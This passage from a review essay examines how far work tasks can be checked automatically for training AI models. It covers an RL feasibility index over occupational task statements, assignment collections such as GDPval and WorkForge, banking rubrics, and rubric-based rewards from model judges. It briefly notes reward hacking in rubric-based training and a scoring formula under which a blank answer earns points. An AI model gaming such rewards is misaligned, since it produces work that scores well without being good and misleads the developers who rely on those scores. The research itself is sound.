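| 8 | At most 25% | At most 14% |
| 7 | 25–50% | 14–28% |
| 6 | 25–50% | 14–28% |
| 5 | 50–75% | 28–42% |
| 4 | 50–75% | 28–42% |
| 3 | At least 75% | 42–56% |

The share of statements that count as verifiable therefore depends heavily on the cut-off. Someone who wants a program to check the outcome without a model might require a score of 9 or 10. Judging by the quartiles, at most 14 per cent of all statements would then qualify, and the share could be much lower. Someone who accepts a 5 could report a figure two or three times as high from the same data. The instructions printed with the first version describe only the two ends of the verification scale, so they don't specify the score below which a program's check is no longer enough.

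At least one in four computer-based tasks score 7 or better, but perhaps only one in seven of all tasks do, because the gate gives a zero to work such as carpentry. A zero means that a developer can't train a model on the task in software alone, not that nobody can check the work. A carpenter can use a level to check that a shelf is straight, and a camera might be able to do the same for a robot.

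Counting workers instead of task statements would probably make physical work look less common. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink matched their index to 93.7 million job records from October 2022, which Revelio Labs compiles from public professional profiles. The 393 occupations at or below the median on both this index and an older measure of AI exposure, most of them physical, accounted for 16 per cent of the records, while the 399 above both medians accounted for 75 per cent. Labourers may be less likely than office workers to have a professional profile, which would exaggerate the gap, although applying Revelio's sampling weights changes these percentages by only about one point.

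### The occupations at each end

In the first version, data entry keyers had the highest score, 71.0. Correspondence clerks and proofreaders came next with 68.6 each, followed by credit clerks, payroll clerks and statistical assistants. The revised ranking is similar, with data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks still at the top and tax preparers now in the top ten. Most of these jobs involve converting information from one form to another according to rules.

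Dishwashers, stonemasons and carpenters' helpers ranked at the bottom in the first version, with scores of zero, because all their tasks failed the gate. The model never scored those tasks for verifiability, so the zeros don't measure it.

Among occupational groups, office and administrative support had the highest average score in the first version, at 49.2. This was slightly ahead of computer and mathematical occupations, at 47.1, even though code was one of the first things developers trained models on with automatic checks. Software occupations also include tasks that no test suite can grade, such as finding out what a client needs. Some of the difference could come from the other seven dimensions, for example if clerical tasks vary less from one instance to the next.

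Most of these occupations also rank high on the older measure of exposure, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024). They give a task one point if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality of the work, half a point if the model would need additional software to do so, and zero otherwise. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that this measure describes what was technically feasible around early 2023. The two measures need not match task by task, because a language model could halve the time a worker spends on a report that no program could grade.

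Across all occupations, though, the two measures are closely correlated (0.91), mainly because physical work scores low on both. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only tasks that pass the gate, the correlation fell to 0.38.

The measures disagree on some occupations. Railroad conductors, nuclear reactor operators and managers of biomass power plants score low on exposure but high on feasibility. Their work involves little writing, but instruments record what happens, and a developer could simulate much of the equipment. Microbiologists and chemical technicians score high on exposure but low on feasibility, as did chief executives and musicians in the first version. A language model can help a chief executive draft a strategy, but a developer can't easily simulate the following five years to see how it turns out.

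These two groups each contain 48 occupations, and they differ in seniority as well as subject. About 44 per cent of the positions in the group with high exposure and low feasibility are at manager level or above, compared with about 12 per cent in the other. Membership of the groups is not very stable, however. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink removed the physical tasks and recalculated the medians, they found 150 occupations with low exposure and high feasibility, only 17 of which had been in that group before. Much of the disagreement over particular occupations therefore seems to depend on how each measure treats the physical part of the job.

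### What the verification score measures

Under the model's instructions, even subjective tasks are feasible for reinforcement learning if someone can break them down into verifiable criteria. With the five-year horizon, a score of 7 could therefore mean that a program can check most of the work today, or that a model judge with a careful rubric might grade it well in 2031. Counting every 7 as checkable would probably overestimate how many tasks are checkable.

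Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink wanted to measure which tasks developers could use for reinforcement learning at all, so it made sense to give credit for rubrics. A developer with a good enough rubric doesn't need a program. The score is misleading only if someone reads it as an answer to the narrower question of whether a program can check a task's outcome.

The full index would be a worse way to answer that question because high scores on other dimensions can make up for poor verifiability. In the payroll example, lowering the verification score from 9 to 3 reduces the index only from 72.2 to 63.9, still well above the average of 52.0 for tasks that pass the gate. A task with the lowest possible verification score and a 10 on every other dimension would get 87.5.

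The ranking of correspondence clerks, who write replies to customers' letters, may be an example of this. They scored slightly above payroll clerks in the first version, although a program can check a payslip far more completely than a reply to an angry customer. Letters do well on several other dimensions, since they are pure text and leave a finished product. (The scores are averages over every task in the occupation, so the letters may not account for the whole difference.)

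Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task that is perfectly verifiable but impossible to simulate is no more suited to reinforcement learning than one that can be simulated perfectly but not verified. This seems right, but it supports using the lowest score, or multiplying the scores, better than it supports averaging them. If training needs both a grader and an environment, a high score on one can't make up for lacking the other. They already treat the physical requirement this way, giving a zero to every task that fails the gate regardless of its other scores.

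Using that score alone to study verifiability is a problem because the eight scores are closely related. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink ran a principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted combination of the scores that captures the most variation. It accounted for 69 per cent of the variance, compared with the roughly 12.5 per cent expected if the scores were unrelated.

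The high correlations between dimensions have two possible explanations. The dimensions may go together in reality, since a task in a fully digital setting is likely to give quick feedback and leave an output that a program can inspect. Or the scores may all reflect the model's overall judgement of how suitable the task is for AI. The second explanation is plausible because the model produces all eight scores in a single response, after describing the task as a whole. Scoring each dimension in a separate request, without including the others, would help distinguish the two. If the correlations stayed as high, the second explanation would be less likely.

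In *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures*, GPT-4.1-mini rated 18,796 O*NET task statements three times each on five dimensions. One dimension runs from tasks that need heavy judgement or legally accountable sign-off to those with "clear, verifiable success criteria". In a factor analysis, the other four dimensions loaded heavily on one factor, while a separate factor consisted almost entirely of this one. Occupations with more digital work tended to score lower on this dimension, with a correlation of about −0.5.

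Scores for individual occupations show why. Helpers to painters and plasterers got the maximum score of 5, because their work needs little judgement and it is clear when it is done. Insurance underwriters got 2.4 and data scientists 2.8. In the RL Feasibility Index, the gate removes most of the helpers' work before the model scores verification. Among the jobs that remain, the same study gives word processors and typists 4.6 and payroll clerks 3.7, so scores for computer work vary widely.

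These results don't refute the single component in the index. The factor analysis covers whole occupations, including physical ones, while Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink analysed only individual tasks that pass the gate. The dimension also combines three questions, about judgement, accountability and success criteria, and the same task can score differently on each. A tax preparer's arithmetic is easy to check even though someone has to sign the return and take responsibility for it.

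The study also rescored 100 tasks with paraphrased instructions to test whether the wording matters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the two sets of scores agreed at 0.55 for judgement and success criteria, the dimension closest to verifiability, and at 0.74 to 0.90 for the other dimensions. This dimension may therefore be the hardest to score consistently, although the sample is small and newer models may do better than the older, cheaper one used here.

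### Would a different model give the same answer?

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink obtained similar results with all three of their models. Of the statements they could match with Eloundou and colleagues' data, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 10,011 through the gate, GPT-5.6 Luna 10,238 and GLM-5.3 10,087. Each model's occupation scores have a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.92 with the older exposure measure.

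This is some evidence that the ranking of occupations isn't specific to one model, but models whose scores correlate can still give very different shares of tasks above a cut-off. If one model scored every task two points higher than another, their scores would correlate perfectly, but every task the second model rated 5 would get a 7 from the first. With quartiles like those in the revised version, a two-point difference would be enough to double the share of tasks counted as checkable.

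The two versions of the paper show a smaller shift of this kind. The first version used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a mean verification score of 4.5, with quartiles of 3, 4 and 6. The revised version used Gemini 3.8 Flash and had a mean of 5.2, with quartiles of 3, 5 and 7. At most a quarter of the tasks that passed the gate could have scored 7 or more in the first version, while at least a quarter did in the revised version. The tasks haven't become easier to check, though some other change between the versions might explain part of the difference.

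One of the paper's findings about pay changed much more. The first version used job records from October 2022 and found that, at the same level of seniority, a salary about 2.7 times as high (one unit of log salary) went with an index 12.7 points higher. The revised estimate is −1.5, too small to distinguish from zero. The new scores may not be the only cause, because Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink may also have prepared the salary data differently. The relationship with seniority changed less, and people in the middle of the hierarchy have the highest scores in both versions.

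Research on the older exposure measure has found even larger differences. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three frontier models the same tasks and instructions, based on those of Eloundou and colleagues. The models' labels matched only 57 to 73 per cent of the time. Two raters choosing evenly at random among the three labels would agree about a third of the time. Mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the lowest and the highest model. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes this as a range from 14 to 51 per cent of the average job's tasks. Yin's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) gives the same figures as shares of occupations with high direct exposure. The factor of 3.6 in mean exposure fits the first description.

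The choice of model also changed the estimated effect of exposure when Yin and colleagues used the scores to study employment by county. The effect was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, and positive but not significant with another's. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compared seven models and found a narrower but still considerable spread in mean scores, from 0.205 to 0.369.

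Verifiability ratings may be more stable than exposure ratings. To say whether a language model could halve the time a task takes, the rater needs a view of what language models can do, and that view may well differ between a rater model trained in 2023 and one trained in 2025. The rater doesn't need such a view to say whether a payslip has a correct answer. The five-year horizon reduces this advantage, because the rater has to predict how reliable model judges will be.

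Asking the model to explain its scores doesn't guarantee that they are sound either. *Who Counts as Exposed?* prints some of the reasoning one model gave for its labels. For pest control workers recording their hours, the model cited the low level of automation in the job as a sign that AI could do more of it. For gathering customer data for a sales strategy, it cited moderate automation as a reason to expect AI to assist people without replacing them. Either inference might be defensible, but with both available, the model can justify whichever label it was already likely to give.

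Agreement among models wouldn't prove that they were right, because they learn from overlapping text and could make the same mistakes about, for example, how much judgement a claims clerk uses. Comparison with human raters gives some reason to worry about this. Among tasks that pass the gate, the RL Feasibility Index correlates at 0.38 with GPT-4's exposure labels, but at −0.10 with the labels that people produced using the same scheme. Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' dictation, get an exposure score of 0.87 from GPT-4 and 0.23 from the human raters. Language models may share general assumptions about which tasks suit AI, and these may affect their scores whatever the question is. GPT-4 may also have interpreted the tasks better than the people did, or the human labels may just be noisier.

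Yin and colleagues call it "circular" to have the technology under study measure itself, and they recommend that researchers report results from several models. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) also suggests giving the model evidence retrieved from outside sources and O*NET survey data, such as how automated a job already is and how important it is to be exact, so that the model can rely on more than what it learned in training.

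The main thing missing is a comparison of the scores with real outcomes. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from Equitable Growth, argues that nobody can yet know whether current exposure scores are correct, because there is no evidence to compare the predictions with. The first version of the RL Feasibility Index paper did compare its scores with job advertisements. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, openings fell about 2.9 per cent more for each standard deviation higher on the index, a result of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.085). Even a stronger result would have been weak evidence about verifiability, because openings could have fallen for many other reasons, and an occupation can score high on the index without its work being easy to verify. The paper's abstract says that its rubric was "validated against confirmed deployment cases", but its conclusion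 leaves validation against human experts and actual adoption for future work.

Researchers could test the verifiability scores more directly, without waiting for labour-market effects. They could draw a random sample of statements at each score, write an assignment and a grader for each one, and count how often the grader's marks match those of a qualified person. If most of the 7s had reliable program checks and few of the 5s did, a cut-off at 7 would roughly separate the tasks that programs can check reliably from those they can't.

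### Other attempts to sort the inventory

In 2018, well before anyone trained language models on verifiable rewards, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues published a measure for scoring occupational tasks called "suitability for machine learning". According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), it gives equal weight to 23 factors, including whether a machine can read the output, how routine the task is, how much data is available and how much is at stake. Machine-readable output makes automatic checking easier, but the other factors can outweigh it, as they can in the newer index. A low-stakes task with plenty of data could therefore score well even if a program couldn't grade its outcome.

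Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, came closer to the direct test because they both rated tasks and built graders. They began with 2,058 core tasks from 123 occupations in management, business and finance, and computing and mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and tools each task requires and judged whether a remote, practical exam could test it. They then kept only tasks that a model could complete by reading and writing text, without tools, which left 149 tasks, or 7 per cent.

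For each of these, a language model wrote an exam in six steps: an overview, instructions for the candidate, made-up materials with predictable outcomes, a required format for the answers, an answer key, and a Python script to score submissions. One exam might give a tax preparer a client's details and ask for the tax owed. The system then ran the script on the answer key. If the key scored less than 99 per cent, the model rewrote the key and the script. After three failures, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler discarded the exam.

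This check can catch a script that rejects its own reference answer, but a script that gives full marks to everything would also pass. The same model wrote the task, the key and the script, so if it got a tax rule wrong, all three could contain the same mistake and still pass the check. Some of the exams may therefore be less reliable than they look.

The 7 per cent is probably too low an estimate of checkable work in these occupations, because most of the restrictions concern how the candidate works and not whether a program can grade the result. The rule against tools would exclude any assignment that requires a spreadsheet, such as Barber and Denain's pivot table, even if the final figures are easy to check. The same rules might well give a figure below 7 per cent for all of O*NET, however, because del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler chose three groups of occupations that involve far more computer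 work than most.

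## How real work deliverables are graded

Raters must give each O*NET task statement a single score, even if the work is only partly checkable. Collections of realistic assignments allow a more detailed measure because graders often score each finished deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a report, on many separate criteria.

### One memo, six criteria

Suppose an assignment gives a model a town's accounts and asks for a spreadsheet and a two-page memo on how to cut $2 million from next year's budget. A rubric for it might have six criteria:

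| Criterion | Suitable grader |
|---|---|
| The proposed cuts add up to at least $2 million | Program check |
| Each department's current spending matches the accounts | Comparison with a reference answer |
| The memo fits on two pages and has the required headings | Program check |
| The totals in the memo match those in the spreadsheet | Program check, if the program can find the totals in the text |
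| The memo explains why each cut is better than the alternatives | Model judge |
| The cuts would do little harm to services that residents rely on | Experienced budget officer, or a model judge in place of one |

Programs could check four of the six criteria, but a memo that proposed closing the town's only fire station could pass all four. Calling the memo two-thirds checkable would be misleading, because the town is paying mainly for the advice.

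### Four collections of assignments

The best-known collection of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which contains assignments from well-paid, mostly digital occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension called GDPWorks. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers. The largest collection is WorkForge, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University generated for training models (*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents*, 2026).

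| Collection | Work covered | Assignments | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy | 1,320, of which 220 are public | Experts compare deliverables; a model can stand in for them |
| GDPWorks | 36 further occupations | 83 | Each assignment has a rubric and expert deliverables for comparison |
| Remote Labor Index | 23 categories of freelance work | 240 | People decide whether a client would accept the result |
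| WorkForge | 40 professional domains | 16,665 | Programs check some criteria and a model judge scores the others |

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based GDPval's assignments on their own work. The assignments were hard to grade automatically, so for the 220 public ones, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the same occupation to rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts often considered style, structure and relevance as well as correctness.

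Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to make the same comparisons. It agreed with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. The gap is larger than it looks because two people choosing at random between two deliverables would agree half the time (somewhat less if they could also declare a tie). Measured against a 50 per cent baseline, the experts were 21 points better than chance and the model 16. The low agreement between experts also limits how well any automatic grader could match them.

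Even so, many of the faults that the experts found in 2025 took little expertise to notice. Some models promised a file and never produced it, and more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 generated contained stray black squares until better prompting eliminated them. A program could detect a missing file, and probably the squares too. As models stop making such mistakes, experts have to rely more on the quality of the work to decide, so a program may be able to settle less of each comparison.

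Snorkel AI, a training data company, created the **GDPWorks** assignments, which bring the combined coverage to 80 occupations, with additions such as environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The assignments take experts a median of 4 hours, compared with 2.34 for the public GDPval ones, and have a median of six reference files instead of one.

Zeinali and colleagues' results so far come from the public GDPval assignments, not from GDPWorks. They had a model compare each AI deliverable with an expert's, guided by a rubric. The model's verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 cases (72 per cent). This is close to the rate at which GDPval's own experts agreed with each other, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 84 per cent. Zeinali and colleagues also counted wins and ties as the same verdict, which makes agreement more likely.

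The Remote Labor Index includes freelance projects in architecture, game development and product design, and half of its projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Mazeika and colleagues tried writing a rubric for each project but found that rubrics often failed to capture whether the project was complete. A deliverable could satisfy the rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

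They therefore asked evaluators to compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In 2025 they thought automated graders could not do this, because an evaluator often had to learn about the subject and explore complicated files.

The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94 per cent of the time, far more often than GDPval's experts did. Much of the difference may come from the poor quality of the AI deliverables, since the best agent at the time completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects acceptably. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. In GDPval, the best model matched or beat the human expert in nearly half the comparisons, so the decisions were closer.

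**WorkForge.** Unlike the other three, WorkForge separates the scores given by programs from those given by judges. It combines workflows described by professionals with real files collected to suit each one. In one example, a teacher tests pupils on a unit and then explains their mistakes. A program could compare the marks in the model's output with the correct ones, but a judge would have to assess the explanations.

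Each WorkForge assignment has 21.9 criteria on average. If $\mathcal{V}^{\text{prog}}$ is the set of criteria that programs check, the program score is the share that pass:

$$S^{\text{prog}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}^{\text{prog}}|} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}^{\text{prog}}} \mathbb{I}[v(W, Y) = 1]$$

Here $W$ is the workspace and $Y$ the files the model produced. The model judge gives each of the other criteria a score $s_v$ from 0 to 10, and their average, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

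$$S^{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}^{\text{sem}}|} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}^{\text{sem}}} \frac{s_v}{10}$$

Suppose an assignment has 12 criteria checked by programs, of which 9 pass, and 10 judged criteria that average 6 out of 10. The program score is 0.75, the judged score is 0.60, and their mean is 0.675. The program score counts for half of the total however many criteria programs check, so if programs checked only four criteria, each would count for more.

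WorkForge tested what the program and judge scores each add by using them to select training examples. It fine-tuned a model on each of three sets of 1,000 attempts. The first set required a program score of at least 0.7, the second a judge score of at least 0.7, and the third a mean of the two of at least 0.7. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long autonomous tasks, the model trained on the program-selected set scored 14.9, the one trained on the judge-selected set scored 15.6, and the one trained on the combined set scored 22.1. The three models ranked in the same order on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work.

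The two scores together were therefore a much better guide to good work than either one alone. The models in this experiment learned by imitating the chosen attempts, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about using the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### Sorting the criteria in investment bankers' rubrics

WorkForge's designers decided which criteria programs would check. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead took rubrics that experts had already written and examined what each criterion requires of a grader. They covered 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking assignments. They drew the assignments at random from a collection of 100 workflows that junior bankers perform, such as modelling a merger. The median rubric has 104 criteria.

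A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the labelling. It first described in its own words what a grader would have to do to verify each criterion. The second stage grouped similar descriptions into nine "capabilities". In the third, the model tagged every criterion with between one and three of the nine, in order of relevance. (Dücker and colleagues derived the nine capabilities from an earlier version of the rubrics, then repeated the tagging on the current one.) The published shares count only the most relevant tag:

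| What the grader has to do | Criteria | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute a figure from its inputs | 522 | 21.2% |
| Inspect fonts, colours, layout and branding | 406 | 16.5% |
| Match a stated figure to the brief or source data | 399 | 16.2% |
| Confirm that required sections, files and columns are present | 322 | 13.1% |
| Trace a value between two places in the deliverable | 227 | 9.2% |
| Check labels, headings and tab names against the specification | 223 | 9.1% |
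| Check disclosures, and whether claims fit the analysis | 129 | 5.2% |
| Check dates, periods and their order | 123 | 5.0% |
| Check accounting rules, such as signs and balances | 113 | 4.6% |

Dücker and colleagues don't divide these capabilities between programs and judges, but their descriptions allow a rough division. The share that programs could check depends on where the line is drawn. The most mechanical capabilities are matching figures, finding required parts, tracing values and checking labels, which together account for 48 per cent of the criteria. Adding recomputed figures brings the total to 69 per cent, and adding dates and accounting rules brings it to 78 per cent. The remaining criteria cover visual presentation and narrative, although a program could check some of these too, for example by reading the name of a font.

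So a program could in principle apply somewhere between half and four-fifths of the criteria. Many of them state the expected value, such as a figure within 5 per cent of $102.1 billion, so the rubric in effect contains a reference answer.

It is hard for a program to find the figure in a model's work, because one model might put it in the third tab of a workbook and another in a footnote to a slide. Dücker and colleagues note that even two criteria with the same label can require different files and tools, so their grader is itself a model that decides which files to open and what code to run. The final comparison may be exact, but the result still depends on the grading model's judgement about where to look. A developer could avoid this by requiring a fixed layout, but that would make the assignment less like the banker's real one.

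The labels are an imperfect guide to what code can check. Dücker and colleagues applied them to a second set of 396 criteria, for personal-assistant work such as managing schedules and contacting people. The category for disclosures and narrative accounts for 17 per cent of that set, compared with 5 per cent of the banking criteria. But some criteria in that category are about whether the assistant sent a message, which a program could easily look up. In the banking set, the same label covers a judgement about a merger's rationale.

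The mix of criteria also differs greatly between the two sets. Matching stated figures and facts makes up half of the personal-assistant criteria but only a sixth of the banking ones, while visual presentation almost disappears. Neither set's mix would be a good estimate of the other's, let alone of the mix across 900 occupations.

Dücker and colleagues also had two practising bankers judge whether the AI deliverables met each criterion. The bankers agreed 92.1 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This is much higher than the 71 per cent agreement on whole deliverables in GDPval. Part of the difference could come from the type of work, but it is also easier to agree on whether a transaction fee is correct than on which of two reports is better. Model judges also make errors when applying such criteria,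 at rates that vary with the kind of criterion.

### What programs can certify in seven fields

The banking rubrics benefit from experts who worked out many of the answers beforehand. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2.8 million texts for which nobody had prepared answers, drawn from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They also collected signs of how people had received the texts, such as whether a reader accepted an answer on a question-and-answer site or an editor put an article on the homepage.

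Language models proposed features that might predict these decisions and wrote a program to measure each one. Two reviewers of the paper objected that a feature isn't verifiable just because code can measure it. In response, Spangher and colleagues audited all 940 program features in their main results. They called a feature "executable" if a deterministic procedure verifies a stated property of the text, such as that code passes its tests, an answer matches a reference or a cited source exists. A "surface" feature is a statistic such as length or readability.

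Only 17 of the 940 features were executable, and all 17 involved running tests on proposed changes to software. Another 918 were surface features, and the remaining five used metadata or learned scores. The audit therefore showed that the programs were much less like verifiers than they had seemed. One of the strongest programs for predicting a story's upvotes measured how the writer divided it into paragraphs and whether the density of verbs increased towards the end. Code can compute both perfectly, but it would make little sense to reward a writer for them.

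Spangher and colleagues then built executable checks wherever they had the data to do so. Each check applies only to texts that contain something for it to confirm:

| Texts | Executable check | Share of texts it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed software changes | Tests pass after the change | 3.7% |
| Proposed software changes | Added code parses | 94% |
| Solutions to competition mathematics problems | Final answer matches the key | 46.2% |
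| Public comments on regulations | Cited laws and rules exist and are relevant | 11–13% |
| Press releases | Revenue and earnings match official filings | 0.6% |
| Press releases | Links work | 20% |
| Academic papers | Figures in tables are consistent | 8% |

The fiction checks applied to 0.4 per cent of stories, and the humour checks to 2.9 per cent of entries in a joke contest. The team found nothing to certify in ordinary jokes. Most public comments cite no legal authority, and most press releases contain no figure that can be checked against a filing.

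A check with high coverage is not necessarily useful. Spangher and colleagues measured usefulness by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Nearly every software change can be checked for whether the added code parses, but this check has an AUC of only 0.53 for predicting whether the project accepts the change. The answer key for competition mathematics had a higher AUC, 0.65, but applied to fewer than half of the solutions. It also did not improve predictions based on surface features, because correct solutions tended to be recognisable from how they were written.

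In law and journalism, the executable checks were no better than chance at predicting which text people chose. People can choose a text for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, so the checks can still be useful to an employer. A company would want to know if its press release had the wrong revenue, even if a newspaper would have covered it anyway. Spangher and colleagues also point out that editors have already removed most of the errors a check could find in published articles.

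Mathematics is the clearest example of people wanting more from an answer than correctness, even in a field that developers regard as checkable. On a mathematics question-and-answer site, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. A model judge applying written criteria, such as whether every step has a justification, reached 0.65 to 0.66.

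Spangher and colleagues estimate that, across their prediction tasks, programs account for 13 to 80 per cent of the preferences that a model trained on the full texts could predict. After the audit, they interpret this as a surface share everywhere except in code. The 80 per cent figure is not the share of the work that a program can verify.

The banking study and this one describe different situations, which may be why most criteria seem checkable in the first and very few in the second. Someone has prepared the banking assignments for grading, with specified contents and expected figures. The texts in the second study are closer to work as it normally arrives, before an expert has written an answer key or a rubric.

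### From criteria to tasks, and from tasks to the economy

Even a precise share of checkable criteria would not determine the share of fully checkable tasks. Suppose ten assignments have ten criteria each, and programs can check 80 of the 100 criteria. Eight of the assignments are fully checkable if the other 20 criteria all belong to two assignments, but none is if every assignment has two of them. The banking rubrics are probably closer to the second case, since they average 22 criteria per assignment on presentation and narrative.

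The share of checkable criteria also depends on how finely the rubric divides the work. In the budget memo, four of the six criteria were checkable, or 67 per cent. If the town has twelve departments and the rubric gives each department's spending its own criterion, 15 of 17 criteria are checkable, or 88 per cent, even though the memo hasn't changed. Figures are easier to split up than advice, so long rubrics will tend to make work look more checkable than it is.

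Weights can correct for this. The town could give the quality of its advice half of the total score, and programs would then determine at most half of the reward. The banking rubrics weight their criteria by importance, but the published shares count each criterion once, whether it covers a missing tab label or an implausible reason for a merger.

These assignments are also not a random sample of the work people do. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations with the largest total pay in each sector, provided that at least 60 per cent of an occupation's tasks were digital. They calculated that share by weighting O*NET's task statements by their ratings. They also left out work that involves extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal data or communication with other people. Each request contains the full context, whereas an employee often has to find out what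 the manager wants.

Mazeika and colleagues began with 64 categories of freelance work and excluded 21, including those that require physical labour and those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also rejected projects that depend on human interaction. WorkForge selects for checkable work even more directly, because its designers first extract facts from the files and then write assignments whose results can be checked against those facts. A high share of criteria that a program can check would therefore mostly reflect how the designers built WorkForge.

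These choices probably make the collections more checkable than work in general, since conversations, tacit knowledge and delayed results are hard for a program to grade. But some exclusions have the opposite effect. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end development, the programming behind a website, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser, even though automated tests work well for it. GDPval's exclusion of proprietary software and personal data would rule out much of a payroll clerk's job, where a program can check nearly every figure.

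## Rubrics and model judges as the source of reward

When no program can grade a piece of work, a model judge can provide the reward by scoring the work against a rubric. The rubric sets the standards and divides the grading into a series of narrower questions.

### From written criteria to a reward

An expert or a language model writes the criteria for one assignment. A model judge then marks each criterion as met or not met in each attempt, and a program combines the marks into a weighted score that serves as the reward.

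For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), lawyers and finance professionals wrote rubrics for 1,100 questions from their work. Each criterion had to test one thing, contain all the information needed to apply it, and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the mark. The experts weighted each criterion from −10 to +10, with 8 to 10 points for essential content, 1 to 3 for optional detail, and negative weights for faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

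Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that handles both kinds of weight. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and the judge's mark $g_k$ is 1 when the criterion holds and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An attempt earns points for every merit it has and every fault it avoids, and dividing by the total keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Suppose the town's budget memo has a rubric with four criteria, and a judge marks two attempts:

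| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why each cut is better than the alternatives | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Describes how each cut would affect residents | +3 | No | Yes |
| States when each saving would begin | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Proposes closing the town's only fire station | −5 | No | Yes |

Memo A gets $(5 + 0 + 2 + 5)/15 = 0.80$ and memo B gets $(5 + 3 + 2 + 0)/15 \approx 0.67$. Memo B has every merit on the list but scores lower because of the fire station.

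A blank page would get 0.33 because it doesn't make the error about the fire station. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by subtracting points for faults and raising any negative total to zero. If the developer then divides by the 10 positive points, memo A gets 0.70, memo B 0.50 and the blank page 0. Switching formulas wouldn't change the advantages that GRPO gives these three attempts, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its spread. The advantages change only when a group includes an attempt whose faults outweigh its merits. The second formula gives every such attempt zero, however serious its faults, so training can't favor the less bad ones.

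### Three designs for a model judge

This use of rubrics spread after Gunjal, Wang and colleagues tested it on medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They had language models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The rubric's essential criteria are the correct formula and a recommended dose of about 150 milliequivalents. A criterion with less weight is explaining why the doctor should start with only part of the calculated amount.

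A model judge can mark each criterion in a rubric separately, with a program combining the marks, or it can read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall from the single score. Separate marks make it easier to see why an attempt scored badly, but someone has to choose a weight for each criterion.

**A judge with a reference answer** compares the attempt with an answer prepared beforehand and scores it from 1 to 10. The comparison is less mechanical than checking one pivot table against another, because good medical advice can take many forms and the judge has to decide which differences matter.

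**Judge comparing two outputs.** The judge reads two attempts and picks the better one. The experts who graded GDPval worked this way, whereas *DAYJOB* (2026), another collection of professional assignments, requires a deliverable to meet every criterion in its rubric. A developer could reward each attempt by the share of other attempts it beats, which takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight. Nobody has to put the standards into words, but the reward doesn't measure absolute quality, because the best of eight bad memos still wins all its comparisons. The average reward stays at one half however much the model improves, so the developer needs another test to see whether training is working.

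Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians:

| Source of reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
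| Judge with a rubric that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

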